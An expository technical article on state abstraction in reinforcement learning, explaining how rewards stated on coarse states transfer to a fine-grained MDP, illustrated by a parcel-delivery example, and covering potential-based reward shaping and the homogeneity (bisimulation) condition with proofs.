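# State abstraction and the transfer of rewards from a coarse model to a fine-grained one

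## Coarse states, fine states and lifted rewards

State abstraction, a technique in planning and reinforcement learning (the study of agents that learn to act from rewards), replaces a detailed model of a decision problem with a smaller one by treating many detailed situations as a single situation. People do something similar whenever they say what they want. Someone who orders a parcel has roughly two conditions of the world in mind, one in which the parcel has arrived and one in which it has not. The delivery robot has to plan in much more detail to satisfy that person's wishes, taking into account its position, speed, battery charge and the surface of the road.

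The transfer problem is to carry the person's reward, the number that expresses how good a situation is, from the coarse model to the fine one without changing what the person would want done. The obvious method is a one-line lookup that gives each fine state the reward of the coarse state it belongs to. Most of the theory concerns when this lookup is enough and what else must be true of the two models for the person to get what they asked for.

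Abel (2020), in *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, illustrates the two levels with a hiker walking back to a tent. In full detail, the hiker's state changes with every small step or tilt of the head. Six coarse states are enough for reaching the tent, including a few regions of the wood, a bridge and the camp, and they leave out details such as the clouds overhead. Like most work on the subject, Abel's thesis starts from the detailed problem, including its reward, and looks for a smaller one that is easier to solve. The transfer problem starts from a reward defined on the coarse states. The definitions are the same in either direction, but someone who has only the coarse reward can't check it against a detailed one to see what was lost, as a researcher compressing a known problem can.

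### Markov decision processes

Both levels take the form of a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states S, a set of actions A, transition probabilities P(s′|s,a) of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s, a reward R(s,a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the probabilities and rewards depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. This restriction matters for much of what follows because a model can satisfy it at the fine level and violate it at the coarse one.

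The discount factor γ multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, so later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 ten steps ahead counts as about 0.35.

A policy π is a rule that picks an action in every state. Its value in a state, V^π(s), is the discounted reward the agent can expect in total if it starts there and follows π throughout. The value satisfies the Bellman equation, which splits it into the reward of the present step and the discounted value of wherever the agent lands next:

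V^π(s) = R(s,π(s)) + γ Σ_{s′} P(s′|s,π(s)) V^π(s′)

An optimal policy has the highest possible value in every state, and V*(s) denotes that value in state s. The value loss of a policy π in state s is V*(s) − V^π(s). When there is both a coarse and a fine model, the loss that matters is the loss in the fine model, because the agent acts in that model.

### The state map and the averaged coarse model

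The standard notation for relating two MDPs comes from *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman, 2016), which builds on earlier work by Li, Walsh and Littman. The paper uses the terms "ground" and "abstract" for what we call "fine" and "coarse" MDPs. A state map φ sends each fine state s to one coarse state φ(s). The fine states that φ sends to the same coarse state x form a block. We assume that both models have the same actions. This is often unrealistic, since people think in terms of errands and robots act through motor commands, but it keeps the definitions short.

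Given a fine model and a state map, how likely is it that an action taken in coarse state x leads to coarse state y? The fine states in the block of x may disagree about this, so the modeller has to average over them. For that purpose each fine state gets a weight ω(s), and the weights within a block add up to 1. The averaged coarse model is then

R̄(x,a) = Σ_{s: φ(s)=x} ω(s) R(s,a)

P̄(y|x,a) = Σ_{s: φ(s)=x} ω(s) Σ_{s′: φ(s′)=y} P(s′|s,a)

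The bar marks quantities of the coarse model. The coarse probability of moving from the block to y is the weighted average, over the fine states in the block, of each state's total probability of landing anywhere in y. Abel and colleagues place no other restriction on the weights. The weights could reflect how often each fine state occurs, be equal for all fine states in the block, or be zero for all but one fine state, which then represents the rest.

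*Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (Rosas, 2026) gives a more general version in which the state map is probabilistic, so one fine state can belong partly to several coarse states, and actions have their own map. The formulas above are the special case with a deterministic state map and unchanged actions. The general version shows that a coarse model has two separate parts, an assignment of fine states to coarse states and a set of weights on the fine states that each coarse state might stand for. People who describe their wishes in coarse terms usually have some idea of the assignment but seldom any idea of the weights, although their sense of what tends to happen when they act depends on those weights.

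### The parcel example

A small example is enough to show all of this at work. A parcel is either undelivered (coarse state D) or delivered (coarse state G). The person's reward is 1 in G, after which the episode ends, and 0 in D. The agent's model splits D into two fine states, d1 with a dry road and d2 with an icy one. The road does not change during the episode. At each step the agent chooses between two actions:

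| Action | Chance of delivery on the dry road (d1) | Chance of delivery on the icy road (d2) | Chance of delivery in the coarse model (D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| fast | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| slow | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

If an attempt fails, the parcel stays undelivered and the agent can try again. The discount factor is 0.9. Three quarters of deliveries start on a dry road, so the weights are 0.75 for d1 and 0.25 for d2, and the coarse entry for "fast" is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.8.

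Suppose the agent repeats an action that delivers with probability p. The reward arrives one step after the successful attempt, so the value V of the undelivered state satisfies V = 0.9 × (p × 1 + (1 − p) × V), which gives V = 0.9p / (0.1 + 0.9p). For "slow", V is 0.863 on both roads and in the coarse model. For "fast", V is 0.890 on the dry road, 0.818 on the icy road and 0.878 in the coarse model. The optimal policy is therefore "fast" in the coarse model, but in the fine model it is "fast" on the dry road and "slow" on the icy road.

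The preferred action depends on the weights. If the dry road has a share w of the weight, the coarse chance of a fast delivery is 0.5 + 0.4w, and "fast" beats "slow" only when w exceeds one half. A person whose experience comes mostly from winter could have the same reward and the same two coarse states but prefer the opposite action.

How the weights are estimated also matters. The figure of 0.8 is the success rate of first attempts. Suppose instead that we count every attempt by an agent that always goes fast. Icy deliveries take two attempts on average and dry ones only about 1.1, so the agent's own behaviour raises the share of attempts made on icy roads to 37.5% and lowers the recorded success rate to 0.75. Starre, Loog and Oliehoek (2022) discuss this difficulty in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with State Abstraction*, a survey of agents that learn coarse models from experience.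 Estimates of the coarse model converge if the policy stays fixed, but fixing the policy prevents the agent from exploring efficiently. In the parcel example, the difference between 0.8 and 0.75 doesn't change the ranking of the two actions, but with slightly different numbers it would.

### Lifted rewards and lifted policies

The averaged reward moves from the fine model to the coarse one. The lifted reward goes the other way:

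R(s,a) = R̄(φ(s),a)

This is the lookup described at the start. In the parcel example it puts a reward of 0 on both d1 and d2, and leaves the 1 on G. An agent that plans in the fine model with this reward goes fast on the dry road and slow on the icy one, which is what someone who simply wants the parcel delivered soon would choose if they could see the road. (The vocabulary is not uniform. Rosas uses "lifting" for the step from fine to coarse and "grounding" for the return.)

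Averaging undoes lifting, but lifting undoes averaging only when the fine reward depends solely on the coarse state. Lifting a coarse reward and then averaging it returns the original, whatever the weights, because every fine state in a block has the same reward. Averaging a fine reward and then lifting it gives each fine state the mean reward of its block, which erases any differences within the block.

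A policy can be lifted in the same way. In each fine state, the lifted policy takes the action that the coarse policy takes in that state's block, π(s) = π̄(φ(s)). Abel and colleagues use this construction to study how well the solution of a coarse problem performs in the fine one. In the parcel example, the optimal coarse policy lifts to "fast" on both roads. This is optimal on the dry road, but on ice it is worth 0.818 when the best policy is worth 0.863, a value loss of about 0.045. The loss arises because the coarse policy was chosen using a model that averages the two roads. The reward is the same in both cases and does not cause the loss.

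### Where the ideas come from

State abstraction goes back to the question of when some states of a Markov chain, which is an MDP without actions, can be merged so that the result is still a Markov chain. John Kemeny and Laurie Snell's textbook *Finite Markov Chains* (1960) covers this property, which it calls lumpability. For decision problems, the chronology in Abel (2019), *Abstraction and RL*, starts with Ward Whitt's 1978 work on approximating dynamic programs and continues with methods from the late 1980s that regroup states while solving a problem. Dean and Givan (1997), in *Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes*, then adapted algorithms for shrinking finite automata to MDPs. They call a partition homogeneous if, for each action, all states in a block have the same probability of moving to each block, and they trace the notion to lumpability and automata theory. Their algorithm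 starts from blocks of states with equal rewards and splits blocks until the partition is homogeneous. An exact solution of the resulting small model gives an exact solution of the original.

By the mid-2000s there were many rival rules for merging states. Li, Walsh and Littman (2006), in *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs*, sorted them into five classes according to what the merged states must have in common. The strictest class requires the same rewards and the same transitions between blocks, while the loosest requires only the same best action. Planning in the coarse model gives an optimal fine policy for four of the classes. For the loosest there are counterexamples, in which planning in an averaged model fails to find the optimal action even though all the states in a block share it. *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, by the same three researchers,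 restates the main results.

The theory is still developing. In *Homomorphic Mappings for Value-Preserving State Aggregation in Markov Decision Processes*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) look for conditions weaker than exact agreement under which the best coarse policy is still best in the fine model, and the weights are central to their answer. *Game-Theoretic Foundations for Undiscounted Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) allows a different relabelling of the actions in each fine state, and proves a planning theorem that also covers total and long-run average rewards, where no discount factor reduces the effect of errors far in the future.

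Nearly all the work above treats the reward as part of the fine problem and aims to reduce computation. The question of how to move goals between models arose separately. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (De Blanc, 2011) considers an agent whose programmers specified its goal in terms of one model of the world, and which then replaces that model with a better one. If U is the utility function on the old states and φ maps new states to old ones, the translated goal is U(φ(s)). This is the lifted reward, except that it does not depend on the action. However, De Blanc does not assume that φ is given, and finding it is most of the difficulty in his problem.

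### How the transfer can fail

One problem, as in the icy road example, is that the coarse dynamics can depend on a detail the coarse states hide. The average success probability of 0.8 is correct for a first fast attempt. But failures are more common on ice, so one failed fast attempt raises the probability of ice from 0.25 to 0.625. The chance that a second fast attempt succeeds is then only 0.65, below the 0.7 of going slow. The coarse model still uses 0.8 for that second attempt. What happens next in D depends on what happened before, so the coarse process is not Markov, even though the fine model is an MDP.

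The coarse model therefore overestimates even the policy it recommends. It values "fast" at 0.878, but "fast" actually earns an average of 0.872 over the two roads. Zhao and colleagues prove that coarse values equal the weighted averages of the fine values when the policy leaves the weights unchanged from one step to the next. Here the weights inside D start at 0.75 and 0.25 and shift to 0.375 and 0.625 after a failed fast attempt. An agent that cannot see the road would earn more, 0.875 on average, by going fast once and switching to slow if that fails. That plan requires memory, so no policy that treats D as a single state can express it. Starre and colleagues describe the general case as a partially observable MDP, in which the agent receives only indirect evidence about the true state, and they warn that treating it as an ordinary MDP can produce policies far from optimal. The gap is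 small for the parcel because there are only two roads and each episode is short. A homogeneity test would detect the problem directly from the mismatch between 0.9 and 0.5.

The lookup can also give the wrong reward. It is right if the person does not care which fine state they are in, but a reward stated for a coarse state may only have been an average. Suppose the person gives fast driving on ice a penalty of 0.2 per attempt, and fast driving in general a penalty of 0.05. The lifted reward then applies the 0.05 penalty on both roads, which is too much on the dry road and too little on the icy one.

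The map φ may also be wrong. If it maps a parcel left at the neighbour's door to the coarse state "delivered", the agent receives the full reward for leaving it there, and will do so whenever that door is easier to reach. Accurate transition probabilities do not prevent this, because they only help the agent reach the wrong door more reliably.

Finally, there may be no map. De Blanc gives the example of an agent that should keep a region at a certain temperature. Its programmers defined temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent moves to a quantum model of physics, which may contain no reference to atoms, it has no obvious way to look up the old reward for a new state. De Blanc proposes constructing a probabilistic φ by comparing how the two models behave, which requires them to be similar enough for the comparison to find a sensible match.

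## Choosing what lossless means and what to hand to the agent

A transfer from the coarse model to the fine one can be lossless in four senses:

1. Equal returns: every fine history earns the same discounted reward as its coarse summary.
2. Accurate forecasts: every coarse policy, once lifted, earns what the coarse model predicts for it.
3. Optimal plan: the best coarse policy, once lifted, is also the best policy in the fine model.
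4. Full satisfaction: the agent's behaviour gives the person what they want, including anything their coarse states leave out.

The lifted reward always gives equal returns, but it can fail to meet the other standards. Whether that matters depends on how the person plans to use the coarse model.

### What each standard requires

Equal returns follow from the definition of the lifted reward. For any fine history with states s_0, s_1, … and actions a_0, a_1, …,

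Σ_t γ^t R(s_t,a_t) = Σ_t γ^t R̄(φ(s_t),a_t)

because the two sums agree term by term. A parcel that arrives on the third attempt earns 0.9³ = 0.729 in either description. The identity puts no condition on φ, so it holds even for a map that counts the neighbour's door as "delivered", in which case both sides are wrong by the same amount. It does require the coarse summary to keep every time step. If the person remembers the three attempts simply as "undelivered, then delivered", their version of the return is 0.9.

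This standard is enough for scoring behaviour that has already happened, for instance when a manager compares two robots from their delivery logs.

Accurate forecasts are a stronger requirement. For every coarse policy π̄, its lifted version π and every fine state s, they require

V^π(s) = V̄^π̄(φ(s))

In the parcel example, "slow" passes because the road doesn't affect it, but "fast" fails because its forecast of 0.878 is too low for the dry road and too high for the icy one. Anyone who uses the coarse numbers to make decisions needs this standard. If a courier who always goes fast charged a fee worth 0.875 on the same scale, the person would accept because the forecast is higher than the fee, but would lose on average because the plan earns only 0.872. A homogeneous partition with lifted rewards guarantees accurate forecasts.

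If someone only wants a plan for the agent to carry out, the coarse model's predicted values can be wrong as long as the plan is optimal. Suppose that "fast" succeeded with probability 0.8 on ice instead of 0.5. The coarse model would then predict a value of 0.887 for "fast", while the true values on the two roads would be 0.890 and 0.878. The coarse plan would still lose nothing, because "fast" is the best action on both roads. For a single fixed reward, conditions weaker than homogeneity can ensure that the coarse plan is optimal.

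The implication does hold in the other direction. If the forecasts are accurate for every coarse policy, the best coarse policy is optimal in the fine model. The proof compares the best coarse policy with one that always uses an action a in a block x and otherwise does the same, for any choice of a and x. Let δ be the amount by which the best coarse policy's value in x exceeds the other policy's. Accurate forecasts make δ the same for every fine state in the block. Elsewhere the difference is at most δ, because the two policies differ only in x. An agent that uses a once and then returns to the best coarse policy therefore gains at most γδ over one that uses a every time, so it still falls at least (1 − γ)δ short of the best coarse policy. No single deviation from the best coarse policy therefore increases the value of any fine state, and in an MDP a policy with that property is optimal.

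The quantities above all use the reward the person stated, so they don't measure full satisfaction. A robot could maximise that reward and still leave the parcel out in the rain. An agent can also give the person everything they want when the coarse forecasts were wrong, for example by noticing the ice and slowing down. Full satisfaction matters more the more freedom the agent has to act without supervision. Comparing the two models' transition probabilities can't establish it, because it depends on what the person cares about inside a block.

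### Handing over the reward or the plan

The lifted reward gives the agent a goal and leaves the planning to it. In every fine state, the agent's best policy earns at least as much of this reward as any coarse plan, because every coarse policy lifts to a fine policy that the agent could also choose. This result requires no assumption about weights or homogeneity, but the agent must be able to observe the fine state and must have a correct fine model that it can solve.

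The lifted policy instead gives the agent the person's decisions, including their planning errors. The table shows how this hurts the agent's performance in the parcel example.

| | Dry road | Icy road | Average (three quarters dry) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person's forecast for "fast" | 0.878 | 0.878 | 0.878 |
| Lifted policy: "fast" on both roads | 0.890 | 0.818 | 0.872 |
| Lifted reward: the agent plans finely | 0.890 | 0.863 | 0.883 |

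Here the agent that plans in the fine-grained model beats both the forecast and the lifted plan, but it is only guaranteed to beat the lifted plan. If "fast" were the only action available, the person would still forecast 0.878, but no agent could average more than 0.872.

Planning in the fine model is riskier when the map is wrong, as with the neighbour's door. An agent that plans this way can pick out the occasions when going to that door is convenient, while an agent that follows a lifted policy may end up there only by accident. A lifted policy is also easier to predict and needs no planning, so it can be the better choice for a simple device whose owner has checked that the coarse plan works.

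Another option is to keep the coarse plan but make the coarse model more reliable. *Learning Abstract Models for Strategic Exploration and Fast Reward Transfer* (Liu et al., 2020) does this for video games. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, for example, the coarse state is the player's position and inventory. The method relies on the reward depending only on coarse states, which is the lifted-reward assumption in a slightly different form. A planner chooses moves between coarse states, and separately trained policies carry out each move using the ordinary game controls. A move enters the coarse model only once its policy succeeds reliably.

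Reliability alone is not enough. In Liu and colleagues' example of a player jumping over a hole, the player can always reach "the air above the hole" by walking off the cliff, but then can't reach the other side. The coarse state hides how soon the player will fall. Liu and colleagues therefore count a move as successful only if the player can stay in the new coarse state for some time, a check that people's own coarse models rarely get. When they reused the finished coarse model for new rewards, it earned more than three times as much reward as methods that learned each new task from scratch without a model, with a thousandth of the samples. This is strong evidence for reusing coarse models across rewards, at least where designers can choose which moves the model contains.

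### Handing over the coarse values as advice

The agent can also receive the person's coarse values as hints while it learns. The technique, potential-based reward shaping, comes from Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell (1999). It adds an extra reward to every transition from s to s′:

F(s,s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The function Φ, called the potential, can be any bounded function of the state. The person can pass on their view of how promising each situation is by setting Φ(s) = V̄*(φ(s)), the optimal coarse value of the block. The agent then gets a bonus for moving to a block with a higher coarse value and a penalty for moving to one with a lower coarse value.

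Adding rewards usually changes what is optimal. If an agent gets a bonus each time it enters a promising area, it may learn to go in and out of that area for ever. Potential-based shaping avoids this because the extra rewards cancel. Over the first N steps of a history they add up to

Σ_{t=0}^{N−1} γ^t (γΦ(s_{t+1}) − Φ(s_t)) = γ^N Φ(s_N) − Φ(s_0)

Each intermediate potential Φ(s_t) appears twice with the same factor γ^t, with a plus sign for the step that arrives in s_t and a minus sign for the step that leaves it, so the two terms cancel. If the process never ends, γ^N Φ(s_N) shrinks to zero and only −Φ(s_0) remains, which depends on where the agent starts and not on what it does. The value of every policy in state s therefore falls by Φ(s), and the ranking of policies does not change.

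In the parcel example, the coarse values are 0.878 for D and 1 for G, and the potential is 0 once the episode is over. A failed attempt adds 0.9 × 0.878 − 0.878 = −0.088, and a successful one adds 0.9 × 1 − 0.878 = 0.022. The last step, out of G, adds −1, which cancels the reward there. The values on ice are now −0.060 for "fast" and −0.015 for "slow", and on the dry road they are 0.012 and −0.015. All four are 0.878 lower than before, so the agent still learns to go slow on ice, even though the potential comes from a model in which "fast" is best.

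A potential cannot replace the reward. Without an underlying reward, every policy would have the value −Φ(s), so the agent would have no reason to deliver anything. The person must still give the agent the lifted reward, or a more detailed one if they have it.

The guarantee can break when episodes end. If an episode stops after N steps, the term γ^N Φ(s_N) remains in the proof, and it depends on the agent's final state. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with two final states, one with reward 0 and potential 1000, the other with reward 100 and potential 10. With shaping, entering the first is worth 1000γ and entering the second 100 + 10γ, so the agent prefers the state with no reward whenever γ exceeds 10/99, or about 0.1. His remedy is to treat the potential as zero whenever an episode ends, including at a time limit. A state where one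 episode runs out of time keeps its usual potential in episodes that pass through it. Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko showed that the potential may also change during training, a result that *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on. A person can therefore revise their coarse model while the agent is learning.

Q-learning, a standard algorithm, keeps an estimate of how much each action is worth in each state and corrects it after every step. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) proves that adding potential-based rewards has the same effect as adding Φ(s) to the starting estimates and leaving the rewards alone. Given the same experience, both learners make the same corrections, and with any of the usual rules for choosing actions they behave identically. In the parcel example, the estimates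 for both actions on both roads would start at 0.878. On ice, experience then lowers the estimate for "slow" to 0.863 and the estimate for "fast" to 0.838, the value of one fast attempt followed by slow ones.

In *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, Canonaco, Ardon and colleagues (2024) prove that a good initial guess can greatly reduce the computation needed for value iteration, which finds optimal values by repeatedly applying the Bellman equation. Their bound on the number of sweeps depends on the largest initial error. For the parcel, the bound for values within 0.01 of the truth is 44 sweeps when starting from zero, but only 4 with the coarse potential, because the largest initial error is then 0.015.

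A bad guess can slow learning. Wiewiora points out that an agent whose starting estimates are too low may take exponentially long to find a goal. Grześ cites a related condition for algorithms that explore by assuming the best about unfamiliar states: their guarantees still hold under shaping if Φ(s) is at least V*(s) everywhere. The parcel potential falls just short of this on the dry road, where the true value is 0.890. Coarse values will often fall short too, because an average over a block tends to be lower than the value of the best states in it. The invariance theorem covers what is optimal, not how long the agent takes to find it, and *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) notes that a bad potential can slow learning arbitrarily.

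### Experiments with coarse values as potentials

Taking a potential from a coarse problem goes back at least to Bhaskara Marthi in 2007, according to *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Marthi solved an abstract version of the task to construct the extra rewards automatically. Cipollone, De Giacomo and colleagues tested the approach on simulated buildings with four and eight rooms in *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023). The fine states are positions on a grid, the coarse states are the rooms, and the agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching the goal. In the fine model, each move has a 4% chance of going wrong, and an episode in the larger building ends after 70 steps if the agent has not reached the goal.

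In the small building, ordinary Q-learning worked on its own. In the large one, it did not converge within the roughly 300,000 training steps, while the agent with coarse potentials, averaged over ten runs, steadily reached the optimum. That agent also learned faster than delayed Q-learning, a variant with a proven limit on learning time.

Cipollone and colleagues deliberately break the theorem's condition in this shaping by keeping the potential when an episode ends. With a final potential of zero, every episode that misses the goal has the same return, whether the agent stopped next door to the goal or never left the first room. Keeping the potential gives near misses a higher return, and in the large building this made learning noticeably faster. However, the best policy for the shaped reward may not be the best for the original one, so they run two learners on the same experience. One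 learns from the shaped reward and chooses the actions, while the other learns from the original reward and supplies the final policy. The second learner still converges to the true optimum, provided that the first keeps trying every action.

It is less clear how far the shaped policy itself can fall short. Their bound on its loss is 2|S̄|(ε + γν)/(1 − γ)², where |S̄| is the number of coarse states, ε measures how differently the shaped and optimal policies move between rooms, and ν measures how much the optimal values vary where one room borders another. With eight rooms, γ = 0.98 and a combined error of only 0.001, the bound is 40, though no policy can earn more than 1 in this problem. Protecting the goal therefore depends mainly on the second learner. One of their results does not include that learner. It comes from a harder task in which a robot with continuous movement visits two rooms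 in turn and talks to anyone inside. The extended version of *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* says that the curve for this task shows the policy trained on the shaped reward.

The agent also received faulty coarse models of the large building. One included a nonexistent passage to the goal, and another added a second nonexistent passage. An agent that followed the lifted plan would have kept walking into a wall. This agent still found the best route, though it learned more slowly as the errors grew.

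Canonaco and colleagues argue that the second learner is often unnecessary. For tasks with a single goal, they prove that a potential kept at the end of an episode preserves the ranking of all policies that reach the goal within the time limit. In the eight-room building, their single learner outperformed the pair. However, the proof requires the potential to be highest at the goal, and the restriction to policies that arrive in time is serious when moves can go wrong. Suppose policy A reaches the goal half the time and otherwise ends somewhere with potential 0, while policy B reaches it 45% of the time and otherwise ends somewhere with potential 0.9. Let the goal have reward 1 and potential 1, and ignore discounting and the shared starting term. A earns more of the original reward, but its shaped return is 1.0 and B's is about 1.4. Each move in the eight-room building has a 4% chance of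 going wrong, so no policy is certain to arrive in time, and the theorem covers that experiment only approximately.

The same paper has the largest tests of expert-designed coarse models, on three Atari games. The coarse model of *Freeway*, a game about crossing a busy road, has 177 states and no cars. The coarse models of *Q\*bert* and *Venture* leave out enemies and have about 1.2 million and 107,000 states, respectively. In each game, a simple neural network learned from the game's memory, with and without the coarse potential, and a convolutional network learned from images of the screen for comparison. Shaping sped up learning in *Freeway*, but the final score stayed below that of the convolutional network. In *Q\*bert*, the shaped agent matched the convolutional network with about a quarter of the interactions, though a separate step that standardised the tile colours also helped. The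 gain was greatest in *Venture*, where a player has to carry out a long plan before earning any reward.

These results suggest that coarse values help in practice, but the theorem does not cover them. In *Q\*bert* and *Venture*, the program adds no shaping reward when the player stands still, where the formula would give a small penalty. In *Q\*bert* it also adds 0.1 when the formula gives exactly zero, which happens whenever the player makes the best move in the coarse model. This bonus for following the coarse plan can bring back the planning errors that potential-based shaping is meant to keep out. Canonaco and colleagues acknowledge that such changes may introduce bias and justify them by the scores. They also decided against a coarse model of the treasure rooms in *Venture*, where the best path depends so much on the monsters that a potential that ignored them would mislead the player.

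*Goal-Space Planning with Subgoal Models* keeps closer to the theorem. Its agent plans over a given set of subgoals and passes the resulting values, though suboptimal, to an ordinary learning algorithm as a potential. This improved both algorithms tried and did not change which policy was optimal.

The benefit is not automatic, however. *RECREG* (2026) studies agents that must obey safety rules while they learn. It takes its potentials from the states of a small automaton that tracks whether the agent is following them. With one learning algorithm, these potentials made training slightly unstable and the agent settled on a suboptimal policy. With another, training collapsed to the safest possible behaviour, which earned no reward.

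## Testing whether every coarse reward transfers

Someone who wants parcels delivered quickly this month may care more next month about avoiding failed delivery attempts. They would like to change only the reward and keep the same coarse states and transition probabilities. The test for whether this is safe uses the state map and the fine transition probabilities, not the rewards.

### The homogeneity condition

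For a fine state s, an action a and a coarse state y, let P_φ(y|s,a) be the total probability of landing anywhere in the block of y, which is the inner sum in the formula for P̄(y|x,a). Homogeneity requires these totals to agree within each block:

if φ(s) = φ(t), then P_φ(y|s,a) = P_φ(y|t,a) for every action a and every coarse state y

Only the total probability of moving into each block has to agree. Suppose the agent's model of the parcel also records whether the van is red or white. The van's color doesn't change after a failed attempt, so a red-van state and a white-van state never lead to the same undelivered fine state. The condition still holds because both undelivered states belong to the same block. The icy road violates it, since "fast" delivers with probability 0.9 from d1 and 0.5 from d2.

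Bisimulation also requires equal rewards within each block. *From bisimulation to representation learning via metrics* (Panangaden, 2024) says that related states must have matching immediate rewards and stay related after the transition. A lifted reward meets the first condition automatically, so homogeneity and bisimulation are the same test for lifted rewards. Li, Walsh and Littman call it model-irrelevance, the strictest of their five classes. The name "bisimulation" comes from the idea that two such systems can simulate each other, so that, as Rosas puts it, everything that can be done in one can also be done in the other.

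Under homogeneity, the weights no longer matter, because an average of equal totals is the same whatever the weights. People with winter experience and people with summer experience would then arrive at the same coarse model.

### Why homogeneity is enough

Take any coarse policy π̄ and any coarse reward R̄. The coarse Bellman update turns a function V̄ on coarse states into a new one:

(T̄V̄)(x) = R̄(x,π̄(x)) + γ Σ_y P̄(y|x,π̄(x)) V̄(y)

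Let T be the corresponding update in the fine model, with the lifted reward and the lifted policy. Now lift V̄ itself, so that V(s) = V̄(φ(s)), and apply T. Writing a for the action π̄(φ(s)),

(TV)(s) = R̄(φ(s),a) + γ Σ_{s′} P(s′|s,a) V̄(φ(s′))

= R̄(φ(s),a) + γ Σ_y P_φ(y|s,a) V̄(y)

= (T̄V̄)(φ(s))

The second line groups the next states by block, and the third uses homogeneity. Lifting and then updating therefore gives the same result as updating and then lifting.

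The coarse update leaves V̄^π̄, the coarse value of π̄, unchanged, so the fine update leaves its lifted version unchanged too. The fine update leaves only one function unchanged, because it multiplies the largest gap between any two functions by at most γ. That function is the fine value of the lifted policy, so V^π(s) = V̄^π̄(φ(s)) and the person's forecast is exact from every fine state.

The same three-line argument works if each update uses the best action instead of π̄'s action. So for any reward on the coarse states, V*(s) = V̄*(φ(s)), and the best coarse policy lifts to a fine policy that is optimal even among policies that use the details inside the blocks.

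Zhang (2026), in *A Contractive Feedback Semantics for Reinforcement Learning*, proves both results for models that may have infinitely many states and for policies that choose actions at random. Zhang, Luo and Baltieri (2026), in *Compositional Behavioral Semantics for State Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, extend the idea beyond rewards. They treat homogeneity as a map between two systems that preserves one-step behaviour, and prove that a broad class of properties defined step by step, including safety conditions as well as values, can be carried along such a map. This is useful for someone who wants to include a rule, such as never entering a certain coarse state, without expressing it as a number.

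### Why nothing weaker works for every reward

The converse also holds when there are finitely many states and γ is greater than 0. Suppose that for each action a, the policy "always do a" has the same value at all states within each block, whatever reward the person puts on the coarse states. Then the partition is homogeneous.

To prove it, fix an action a. Each coarse reward r produces a fine value function, which by assumption is constant on blocks and so amounts to a function u on the coarse states. This defines a map from coarse rewards to coarse values, with three properties:

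1. It is linear, because expected discounted rewards add up and scale with the reward.
2. It is one-to-one. The Bellman equation recovers the reward from the value function, so two different rewards cannot have the same values.
3. It is onto, meaning that every function on the coarse states is the value of some coarse reward. With n coarse states, rewards and values are both lists of n numbers, and a one-to-one linear map between spaces of the same finite dimension always reaches everything.

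Now pick a coarse state y. By the third property, some coarse reward r gives "always do a" the value 1 throughout the block of y and 0 everywhere else. The Bellman equation for this reward reads

r(φ(s)) = 1[φ(s)=y] − γ P_φ(y|s,a)

where 1[φ(s)=y] is 1 if s lies in the block of y and 0 otherwise. Two fine states in the same block have the same left-hand side and the same first term on the right, so they must have the same P_φ(y|s,a). Since y and a were arbitrary, the partition is homogeneous.

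In the parcel example, a coarse reward can give the undelivered state the value 1 and the others the value 0 for "slow", but not for "fast". For "slow", the reward is 1 − 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.73 per attempt in the undelivered state. For "fast", it would have to be 1 − 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.91 on the dry road and 1 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55 on the icy one, but a reward that treats "undelivered" as a single state must be the same on both roads.

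Because of linearity, it is enough to test, for each action, one reward per coarse state, equal to 1 in that state and 0 elsewhere. This test is mainly useful when returns can be measured but the transition probabilities are unknown. If the probabilities are known, comparing them directly is easier.

The converse applies only to forecasts, not to plans, because if the agent had only one action, every coarse plan would be optimal for every reward, however bad the forecasts were.

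### Earlier versions of the converse

The closest earlier result is a theorem about successor features, which in this setting are the expected discounted numbers of visits to each coarse state. Lehnert and Littman (2019), in *Successor Features Combine Elements of Model-Free and Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, consider an agent that takes some first action and then follows a coarse policy. If all fine states in a block have the same expected visits and the same rewards for every first action, then the states in each block are bisimilar. Checking a single coarse policy is enough, because the agreement then holds for all the others.

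The expected discounted number of visits to y is the value of a reward of 1 in y and 0 elsewhere, so this condition is closely related to the one above. The proofs are also similar. Lehnert and Littman recover the transition probabilities by inverting the matrix of expected visits, which plays the role of the one-to-one map above. Their condition varies only the first action, while the one above repeats one action forever.

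Testing with a single fixed reward can miss differences between states that are not bisimilar. Lehnert and Littman give an example with five states. State A always leads to C, which gives a reward of 0.5 at every step. State B leads with equal probability to D or E, one of which gives a reward of 1 at every step and the other 0. The expected rewards from A and B are the same at every step, so they have the same value under every policy. But they are not bisimilar, and a new reward given only in D would make their values differ. Mahadevan (2026) points out in *Universal Decision Learners* that merging states with equal optimal values need not produce a bisimulation, and suggests that recording the values of all relevant policies would. The five-state example shows that recording these values is not enough if the reward stays fixed.

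Another mistake is to compare only what can happen from the start. Panangaden illustrates this with two vending machines that take a cup and a pound and then dispense tea or coffee. Both can produce the same sequences, but one lets the customer choose after paying, while the other has already made the choice internally. The converse avoids this mistake because it requires equal values inside every block, including the block of states in which the customer has just paid. Pressing "coffee" in those states has different results in the two machines. In *Equivalence Relations in Fully and Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Castro and Panangaden compare bisimulation with the equivalence of observation sequences and find that the relationship between the two equivalences depends on how much of the state can be observed.

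### Reward-predictive representations

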